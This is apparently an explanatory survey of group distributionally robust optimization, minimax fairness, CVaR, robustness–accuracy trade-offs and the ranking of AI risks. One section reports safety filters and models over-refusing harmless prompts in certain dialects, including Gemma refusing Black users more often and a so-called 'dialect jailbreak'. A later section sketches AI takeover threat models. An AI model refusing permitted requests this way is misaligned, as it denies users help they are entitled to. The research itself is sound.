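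| | Speed | Majority's weight | Minority's weight | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| After step 1 | −0.59 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 2.53 |
| After step 2 | −0.63 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 2.64 |

In step 1 the minority's weight grows by a factor of e^0.324, or 1.38, which makes it 0.58 after rescaling. The gradient is 2 × (−0.8 − 1) = −3.6, so the speed rises by 0.1 × 0.58 × 3.6 = 0.21. In step 2 the majority user's loss is only 0.17, so the weights hardly change and the speed falls by 0.03. Over many more steps the speed settles near 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. The average loss over all users rises from 0.36 to 1, which an engineer who judges systems by their average would call a bad result.

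Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of the algorithm, which trained only on the worst group at each step, could be unstable. Their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They proved that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, as it is in the app. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover the models they wanted to train.

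A simpler approach is to fix the group weights in advance and minimize the weighted average loss. When the loss is convex, some fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. When the loss isn't convex, such weights may not exist. Suppose a model has only three possible settings. One gives two groups losses of 0 and 1, another gives them 1 and 0, and the last gives both groups 0.6. Group DRO picks the last setting. But with any fixed weights, one of the first two settings has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, so the last setting is never picked.

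### Waterbirds, blond men and the word "never"

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a misleading clue that usually, but not always, goes with the right answer.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a network can classify most training images correctly from the background alone. The four groups are the combinations of bird type and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

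In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to predict whether someone's hair is blond. Few of the blond people are men, so a network can use gender as a clue. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups formed by hair color and gender, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody". The researchers divided the pairs into six groups, according to which of the three answers is correct and whether the second sentence contains such a word.

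The table compares ordinary training, group DRO and equal sampling, which draws the same number of training examples from each group on average. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

| Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
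| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | **91.4%** |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | **88.9%** |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | **77.7%** |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4. Its lead over equal sampling on the two image datasets was small enough that chance may explain much of it, but its lead on MultiNLI was clear. Equal sampling did worse there than ordinary training, apparently because it weighted the rarest group too heavily and the others too lightly.

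### Why large networks needed strong regularization

At first, group DRO hardly helped. Modern neural networks are usually overparameterized, which means they have enough adjustable numbers to fit every training example. After the usual training, the networks got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group. If every group's training loss is close to zero, so are the average and the maximum, and a network that nearly minimizes one also nearly minimizes the other.

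The failures appeared only on new images. A network can learn to use the background for most birds and memorize the 56 waterbirds on land, which doesn't help it classify new waterbirds on land. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both got 41.1% of new images right in the worst group. On MultiNLI, group DRO was less than a percentage point better. Waterbirds was a partial exception, since group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

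Sagawa and colleagues solved the problem with regularization, which covers techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. One technique adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared parameters. For Waterbirds, they raised λ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1. Another technique is to stop training early, in this case after a single pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds.

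| | Ordinary, training images | Ordinary, new images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Regularization on its own greatly reduced accuracy on the smallest groups. A network that can no longer memorize every training example has to get some wrong, and under ordinary training these are the rare ones, because they affect the average loss least. Group DRO gives up some accuracy on the common examples instead. The choice of objective therefore matters most when the network can't fit every example.

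Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 point for the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training concentrates more on the small group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C to 4 made the adjustment too large, and performance on the large groups began to decline.

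The method also helped when the groups were poorly chosen. In another CelebA test, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, to make 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

### Simpler rivals and a harder test

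Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022) that balancing the groups' sizes or weights did about as well overall as more complicated methods. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed last-layer retraining the same year. They argued that an ordinary network learns what a waterbird looks like, but that its last layer, which turns what the network detects into an answer, relies too much on the background. Developers can therefore keep the rest of the network and retrain only the last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. This is quick, and in the original tests it matched group DRO.

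These tests had hundreds of examples from small groups. Delzer and Bender (2026) set a much harder problem in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. In eight of their nine datasets, each small group had only 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. One dataset contains images of tissue samples from two hospitals, and the colours differ slightly between hospitals. In one version, 98% of the healthy samples come from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous samples from the other. A classifier trained in the ordinary way learned to recognize the hospital, and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%. Group DRO raised this to 53.9% and last-layer retraining to 23.0%.

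The table gives averages over all nine datasets.

| Method | Needs group labels | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | yes | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | yes | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | yes | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | no | **84.1%** | **63.4%** |

The last three methods rely on tools for explaining what a classifier responds to. The two ClArC methods find the pattern of activity inside the network that goes with the misleading clue. P-ClArC removes this pattern, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network for responding to it. CFKD uses an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. If a teacher sees that only the misleading clue has changed, the new picture goes into the training set with its original label, which gives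 the small groups more examples.

The ranking is less certain than it looks. Sidney Bender helped invent CFKD. In these tests, its teacher was a second classifier trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images that the network had mostly memorized, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. Group DRO started from a network that had already learned the misleading clue instead of a new one. Delzer and Bender also chose most of the final models by their accuracy on the validation images. A classifier that gets half of a group right has a one-in-four chance of scoring 100% on two images, so luck strongly influenced which models they kept.

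Still, the study shows that group DRO can help even when a group has only eight training examples. It raised worst-group accuracy on eight of the nine datasets, by between one and nearly 50 points. However, the 90% it reached on Waterbirds is not a realistic expectation for other datasets.

### The same objective from fairness research

Fairness researchers reached the same objective under the name minimax group fairness. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), Natalia Martinez, Martin Bertran and Guillermo Sapiro looked for the classifier with the lowest possible risk for its worst-off group. They also required that no other classifier lower one group's risk without raising another's. This rules out classifiers that harm one group without benefiting any other, which minimizing the worst-off group's risk alone would allow.

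Emily Diana and colleagues developed training algorithms for this objective in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021). Training is a game in which a learner fits a model and an opponent shifts weight towards the groups with the highest error, much as in group DRO. They tested the algorithms on datasets where fairness is a concern, and found cases in which minimizing the highest group error was much better than equalizing errors, which can mean making some groups worse off without helping any others.

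They also allow a compromise, which is to set a limit on every group's error and then minimize the average error. At the bank, a limit from 5% to just under 12% would select model B, and a limit of 12% or more would select model A. The limit corresponds to the guaranteed minimum that most groups preferred in Frohlich and colleagues' experiments.

### How much the two communities share

People can use group DRO for different reasons. Someone who wants robustness uses it because the mix of cases may change, and next year's cases might all come from the group that does worst. If she knew that 90% of the bank's customers would always write in the majority language, she would no longer have that reason. An advocate for the minority-language customers would still have his, because a payment that goes wrong hurts the customer just as much when the mix stays the same.

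Robustness and fairness researchers would also list different groups. "Waterbirds on land" is a combination of a bird and a background, so fairness doesn't apply to it. The groups for CelebA include blond men because networks confuse hair colour with gender, not because blond men are disadvantaged. A hospital could use group DRO to stop a classifier from relying on the colour of a tissue sample and still serve poor patients badly if it didn't define groups by income.

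The developers also need to know which group each training example belongs to. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from a tool called SpRAy, which sorts images by the features the classifier relied on. For four of the nine datasets, the labels were too poor to use. On another, a version of the hospital data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with the true labels but 38.6% with SpRAy's, below the uncorrected classifier's 42.1%. Labels for race or income may be no easier to get, because people may not want to give them.

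Group DRO can also concentrate on a group for which the model can barely improve. Suppose a model has a 31% error rate for one group of patients, but no model could get below 30% with the information in their records. For another group, it has a 20% error rate when 5% is possible. Group DRO concentrates on the first group, where the error rate can fall by only one percentage point. Wrong labels have a similar effect, because they keep a group's measured loss high however good the model becomes.

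Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, replace each group's loss with its excess loss, which is the difference between its current loss and the lowest it could reach:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big(L_g(\theta)-L_g^{*}\big)$$

In the example, the excess error is 1 point for the first group and 15 for the second, so training now concentrates on the second. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss L_g* exactly, so the researchers estimate it by training separate models for each group and testing them on patients left out of training. They then lower the estimate slightly, because an estimate that is too high would make a badly served group look well served. On medical data, their full method, which also uses what is learned from one group to help others, reduced the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods.

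Excess loss is a better guide to where more training will help, but it can hide an injustice. In this medical work, each group consists of patients who have had the same tests, and Konti and colleagues prove that having more tests can only lower the best achievable loss. If some patients had few tests because they couldn't afford them, their best achievable loss will be high and their excess loss may be close to zero. The developers would conclude that these patients were already getting the best available predictions, while a fairness researcher would tell the hospital to test them properly.

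Very small groups are hard to train for when the training data has to stay private. Developers often use differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from a model about whether a particular person's record was in its training data. The usual method caps each record's influence on the model and adds random noise. But group DRO gives some records more influence, and the cap can cancel that out. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues instead sample more records from the group that is doing badly, and adjust the cap to how heavily they sample each group. They report much higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of overall accuracy. Other groups' records can still outweigh those of an extremely small group.

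AI safety researchers have the least to gain from group DRO, because an attacker can exploit a rare failure within a group. Suppose the bank's software has an error rate of 5% for each language, but one wording in a million makes it pay out any sum the writer names. That wording hardly affects either group's average, so group DRO would not fix the problem, and a fraudster who found the wording could use it every day. The guarantee about the worst mix also assumes that the messages within each group stay the same after release.

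Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, relax that assumption by adding another maximum inside each group. Their algorithm changes each training example to maximize the loss minus a penalty for moving far from the original. It then uses the losses on the changed examples to weight the groups and adjust the model. This makes group DRO similar to the min-max training that robustness researchers use against adversarial examples. The method prepares a model for modest changes within a group, but a fraudster can write an entirely new message, so the bank would still have to search for such attacks separately.

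## Whether protecting against one kind of worst case costs another

A developer can train a system both to withstand attacks and to serve every group well, but a change that helps with one aim can hurt another. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by a few points in the tests on birds and celebrities, and training against attackers often lowers it more.

### Why a robust classifier can be less accurate

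Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The right answer y is 1 or −1, with equal probability. The classifier sees one strong clue, x₁, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also sees d weak clues, each of which is mostly noise:

$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

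Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.03. A single weak clue points to the right answer only about 51% of the time. But when the classifier averages all 10,000, the noise nearly cancels, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.06 toward the wrong answer, the expected average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 when y is 1, and the classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. A shift of 0.06 is far too small to turn the strong clue from 1 into −1.

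A classifier that used only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. To be right in 99% of ordinary cases, a classifier must also be right in at least four-fifths of the 5% where the strong clue is wrong, which means following the weak clues instead. But these cases look exactly like attacked cases in which the strong clue is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones, so the classifier will get at least four-fifths of those wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. For a classifier that is right in 96% of ordinary cases, the limit is 76%.

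These limits hold even for a classifier whose designer knows all the probabilities, so more data can't raise them. It is much less certain whether photographs resemble this problem. People easily recognize slightly altered photographs, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that today's networks may still get some of their accuracy from features that small alterations can disrupt. They also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many.

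Others think the loss is at least partly fixable. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Preetum Nakkiran's view that robust classifiers lose accuracy because the model family is too simple. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that additional unlabelled data has improved the trade-off.

Robust image classifiers are still usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust classifiers, published from 2018 to 2024, with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. The average loss on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 percentage points, or 3.5 for classifiers designed to withstand a weaker attack. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. About half of the comparisons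 used a similar design because no figure had been published for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average losses ranged from 4 to 14 points. Two robust classifiers beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. The ordinary results came from other publications, so differences in training data or technique may explain part of the gap.

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the benchmark got 93.6% of ordinary images right and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary classifier got 99.5% of ordinary images right. If the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, a calculation like Goodfellow's makes the robust one the better choice once attacks exceed about 7% of all images. The robust classifier gives up accuracy on ordinary images for protection against one threat model. *Generalist++* (2025) points out that robustness drops sharply when testers measure the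 size of an attacker's changes differently from how developers measured it in training.

### Cats, cars and adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so rarity can't explain the differences in the table.

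| Error rate | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ordinary images | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary training, attacked images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Cats paid the most and gained the least. On ordinary images, the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 points to 28.7. (Someone who divides instead of subtracting would disagree that it grew, since the error rate for cats was 6.3 times that for cars before and 5.7 times after.)

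Xu and colleagues proved that, in a simple problem with two classes, adversarial training moves the boundary between them so that the easy class does better on ordinary inputs and the hard class does worse. In that problem, the hard class's drop in accuracy can't be explained just by the network getting worse overall, because the easy class improves.

An invented example with similar features shows why. A classifier sorts items into two equally large classes by comparing a single score to a cutoff. Scores in the easy class average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores in the hard class average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can move any score by 1 toward the wrong class. The table gives the error rates for two cutoffs.

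| | Average, ordinary | Hard class, ordinary | Average, attacked | Hard class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cutoff without an attack (−0.34) | **8.5%** | 12.1% | 25.3% | 25.1% |
| Best cutoff under attack (0.24) | 10.1% | 18.9% | **23.0%** | 35.2% |

Under attack, the easy class's scores are denser around the old cutoff than the hard class's. Moving the cutoff towards the hard class therefore corrects more errors on easy items than it adds on hard ones. The hard class is classified less accurately even under attack, which is the situation the training was meant to handle.

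This happens because min-max training uses the worst case for each input but still averages over the classes. A cutoff of −0.33 would minimize the worst-off class's error under attack, with both classes at 25.2%. The average under attack would then also be 25.2%, about 2 points above its lowest possible value. Much of the conflict in this example is therefore between the average and the worst-off class, and the attack increases it. *GF-Score* (2026) lists several later training methods that respond to this. Some adjust how strong the training attacks are for each class, and one trains directly for the least robust class.

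Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust face-identification system might protect some ethnic communities less well than others, but their experiments don't test this. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence of the reverse conflict, in which giving an underrepresented group more influence on a classifier can make that group easier to attack. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports a milder result, that adversarial training can make a classifier harder to fool without changing the gap between protected groups on ordinary data. It also finds that equalizing how often each group gets a favourable decision can shift the gap in how often deserving members get one, so a developer who fixes one of these gaps has to measure the other again.

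### Filters that misread dialects

Many language systems have filters to stop abuse and dangerous requests, and these filters offer more direct evidence about effects on people. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The people who labelled the data were part of the problem. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

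Making a toxicity filter more lenient doesn't necessarily close the gap in false positives between dialects. In a small teaching demonstration, *How AI Fails* (2025), one toxicity model wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard English at almost every threshold.

Newer filters have similar faults. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than harmless prompts in standard American English. Another, PromptGuard, blocked about 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with about 20% in standard English. Typing errors of similar size didn't have the same effect, so the filters were not just reacting to unfamiliar text. But the filters blocked harmless prompts in Indian English at almost the same rate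 as those in standard English, and one filter missed slightly more of the toxic prompts when they were written in dialect.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete about 2,200 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were white. It refused far less often when users wrote the instruction in African American English without stating their race.

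Most of the drop in refusals probably came from leaving out the statement of identity, though Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak". About 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. There were 630 of these for users who said they were Black, 116 for African American English and 95 for standard English with no stated identity. Some of the evasions may have been due to confusion instead of caution. The dialect was also artificial, because the researchers created it by rewriting a single instruction.

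Tests can exaggerate these gaps too. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly classified 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of those 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and the test included these for only some groups. When the researchers used sentences that differed only in the group they named, GLM's excess error for Black people fell to 3.6 points. Differences in how often models missed real hatred remained after this correction.

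That explains much of the gap, but the gap is still harmful because people do use reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) measured how well moderation systems' decisions about these slurs agreed with reference labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and nearly every system scored below zero on the slur that Black Americans have most famously reclaimed.

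### Measures between the average and the maximum

A developer can choose a measure between the average loss, which gives small groups little weight, and the maximum loss, which reflects only the worst-off group. One such measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), comes from finance and is the average loss over a stated fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 20%. For ten equally likely losses of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 14, the CVaR over the worst 20% is 11, the average of 8 and 14.

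| Worst share | Losses it averages | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | all ten | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3, 4, 5, 8, 14 | 6.8 |
| 30% | 5, 8, 14 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 8, 14 | 11.0 |
| 10% | 14 | 14.0 |

CVaR equals the mean when the share is 100% and rises to the maximum as the share shrinks. For example, the worst 25% consists of 14, 8 and half of the 5, so the CVaR is (14 + 8 + 2.5)/2.5 = 9.8.

For training, researchers use an equivalent formula, in which Z is the loss and α is the share of cases left out:

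$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_\rho\Big\{\rho+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\rho,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

With α = 0.7, the best cutoff ρ is 5. Two losses exceed it, by 3 and 9, so the average excess over all ten is 1.2. Dividing by 0.3 gives 4, and adding the cutoff gives 9, as in the table. This version lets a computer adjust the cutoff and the model together, without sorting the losses first.

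Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, applied such measures to the average losses of groups. They listed seven conditions that a measure of group losses should meet. For example, the measure must never improve because a group's loss rises, so it can't reward levelling down. Adding the same amount to every group's loss must add that amount to the measure. Unequal losses must always count as worse than their average. They showed that every measure meeting the conditions is also a "coherent" risk measure, a kind that economists already use for an investor's possible losses. Each one splits into two parts:

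$$\mathcal{R}(L)=\mathbb{E}[L]+\mathcal{D}(L)$$

Here L stands for the groups' losses and 𝒟 measures how unequal they are. In the table, the CVaR of the worst 30% is 9, which is the average loss, 4, plus 5. The 5 reflects an investor's caution if the ten numbers are her possible losses, but it measures unfairness if they are the losses of ten equally large groups. Harsanyi's observer likewise treated the positions in a society as risks to herself. Williamson and Menon point out that the two ends of the CVaR scale correspond to Harsanyi's average and Rawls's maximin.

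The trade-off remains wherever developers settle on the scale. In an experiment with classifiers that predicted people's incomes from census data, concentrating on a smaller worst share reduced unfairness between men and women but also reduced accuracy. CVaR is more useful with many groups than with two, because the worst half of two equally large groups is just the worse-off group. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) shows that testing many groups by this more lenient standard can require fewer samples than testing by the maximum. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) notes that developers can apply a risk measure to individual losses instead.

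Like group DRO, CVaR offers little protection against attacks that aren't among the cases.

### Which conflicts developers could avoid

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the conflict in their problem. For photographs, additional data helps, which suggests that at least part of the loss comes from current methods and datasets.

Whether groups' interests conflict depends on the information available to the classifier. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) proves that one classifier can give every group its best achievable result if the same features imply the same answer regardless of group. It can also come close if the features reveal which group someone belongs to, because it can then treat each group differently. Otherwise the classifier has to compromise between groups, and making their losses equal requires either better information or a classifier that is worse than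 necessary for at least one group. A filter that can't tell two dialects apart has this problem with a word that is an insult in one and friendly in the other. Sap's annotators did better once they knew the dialect, but Gemma's evasions show that a model may also respond badly to information about a user's identity.

Most existing experiments can't show how much of the conflict is avoidable, because they measure only two of the three relevant scores: average accuracy, accuracy under attack and accuracy by group. Bunzel's comparison doesn't include groups, and the main tests of group DRO don't include attacks. Xu and colleagues measured all three, but their groups were classes of objects.

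A better experiment would train one network design on several amounts of data, using ordinary training, adversarial training, group DRO and a combination. It would measure each model's average accuracy, accuracy under a strong attack, accuracy for the worst-off group of people, and accuracy for that group under attack. If more data or a larger network raised all the scores together, the conflict would be at least partly due to too little data or too small a network. If every method hit the same limit, the conflict would look inherent, though a better method could still avoid it.

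Testers would try to get harmful requests past a filter while researchers counted the harmless messages it blocked in each dialect. The researchers would need about 3,800 harmless messages in each of the two dialects to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between blocking 2% and 3% of them.

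## Total expected harm or who bears it: ranking the risks of AI

A government with money for only one project might have to choose between testing message filters for dialect bias and checking whether AI models could help someone make a dangerous virus. AI safety researchers usually rank such projects by the total harm they could prevent. Fairness researchers also consider who would suffer the harm and whether those people had any say in it.

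### The case for counting total harm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) notes that people use "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. The last is the most useful for ranking. If a medical chatbot gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations, and each error leads to a claim costing $500,000 on average, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. If a risk has several possible outcomes, its expected harm is calculated like expected loss, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its size, such as the number of people it would kill, and adding the results.

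Ranking by expected harm treats everyone's life as equally important. If the same budget could save either 1,000 people or 900, saving the 900 means 100 more people die, and it makes no difference to them whether the cause was a rare disaster or a common accident. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who doesn't know which of these people she is, would want the larger number saved.

Counting expected harm also corrects people's tendency to neglect unlikely disasters. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) describe a thought experiment by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about three environmental problems. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein would deal with the third problem first, because losing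 200 million people would harm a country far more than a million times as much as losing 200. He worries that governments would leave it until last because it is so unlikely.

Sunstein's reason fits the formula if the size of a disaster includes everything that follows from the deaths, such as the collapse of hospitals and food supplies. Irreversibility also adds to the size. Human extinction would be permanent and would prevent all later generations from existing, whereas a bank can retrain a biased lending model.

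The argument works even without counting those later generations. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and lowering it to 4.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

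However, the biggest risk isn't always the best one to work on. Suppose a million dollars of safety research would lower the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million. That would save 80 lives in expectation. If a hospital could save 100 lives by spending the same amount on a better algorithm, the hospital should get the money. Anyone who ranks projects by expected harm has to estimate how much each project would change the probability of harm, and nobody has a good way to measure this for extinction.

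### The case for asking who bears the harm

Researchers can also check whether work on the hospital's algorithm succeeds, but no one can run a similar check on a project to prevent extinction. Obermeyer and colleagues measured how the health algorithm treated Black patients and tested whether a new version was less biased.

Those patients also had little power to refuse. The hospital chose the algorithm, and most patients probably never knew it existed. Calculating total expected harm means adding a patient's loss and the hospital's savings together, regardless of who owes what to whom. But someone put at risk for another person's profit can reasonably ask that person to stop or pay compensation, even if the profit is larger than the expected loss.

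Present injuries also barely affect a total that includes extinction. If a forecaster lowers her estimate of the probability of extinction from 5% to 4%, the expected number of deaths falls by 80 million. The mistreatment of 1,000 patients is tiny compared with the uncertainty in her estimate, so it could never affect her ranking. Critics fear that people who suffer injustice now will have to wait until somebody has dealt with every speculative danger. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls this "deferred justice".

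### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Critics also object that a large enough imagined loss can outweigh anything. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10²⁰ future lives is an expected loss of 100 million lives. Anyone can win the argument by assuming a larger loss, and no evidence could show whether the chance is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion.

Many safety researchers reply that they don't think the probability is tiny. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) bases the case for existential risk on three claims: machines could become far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, this could happen fairly soon, and such machines may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless developers take great care. Someone who gives the first claim a probability of 50%, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third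 20% if both are true gets a combined probability of 5%. Even a probability of one in 1,000 would mean eight million expected deaths among people alive today.

This answers the objection only for people who accept the estimates. The survey measured researchers' opinions, and there are no past cases of human-level AI to check them against. Häggström quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who dismisses existential risk from AI as a "ghost story", and he agrees that if she is right, the money should go elsewhere. If the probability of extinction were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would be eight. Much of this dispute is about how likely extinction is, so two people who both rank risks by expected harm could still take opposite sides.

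### A thousand people or ten million

Even people who agree on every probability can disagree about how to rank risks. Suppose a country of ten million people must accept one of three policies. The first will certainly injure 1,000 people whose names are already known. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring all ten million. The third gives each person a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of injury.

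| | Expected injuries | Highest risk for any one person | Likely number of injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named people | 1,000 | 100% | exactly 1,000 |
| Shared risk | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0, or very rarely 10 million |
| Separate risks | 1,000 | 0.01% | about 900 to 1,100 |

These policies are equally bad if we look only at expected numbers. Most people would want to know more, and economists distinguish two kinds of fairness that might matter to them. Fairness ex ante, or beforehand, means everyone faces a similar chance of harm. The shared risk and the separate risks are perfectly fair in this sense, while the policy that injures named people is extremely unfair. Fairness ex post, or afterwards, means people end up with similar results. The shared risk is fair in this sense too, because either everybody is harmed or nobody is.

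Rheinberger and Treich give an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying however they divide themselves among the planes. Schelling thought they should fly together, because if they took four different planes, one of them would certainly die and leave the others to grieve. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs at least one of them to survive.

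Both kinds of fairness therefore favour the shared risk over injuring the named people. A fairness researcher can add that each named person has a much stronger complaint, because the policy is certain to injure her, while each person under the shared risk faces at most a 0.01% chance of harm. But if the disaster happens, ten million people will have that stronger complaint, and there may be nobody left to compensate them. Equal chances may also be unfair to people who have already borne more than their share, and *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* proposes taking this historical inequity into account.

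### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for spreading risk evenly conflicts with a preference for avoiding catastrophes. Keeney and Winkler distinguished two kinds of fairness more explicitly in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985).

The simplest case has two people with independent risks of death, p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is larger. Suppose a planner makes the risks more equal by moving an amount δ from the first person to the second, without making the second person's risk the larger one. The expected number of deaths stays the same, but the chance that both people die changes to

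$$(p_1-\delta)(p_2+\delta)=p_1p_2+\delta\,(p_1-p_2-\delta)$$

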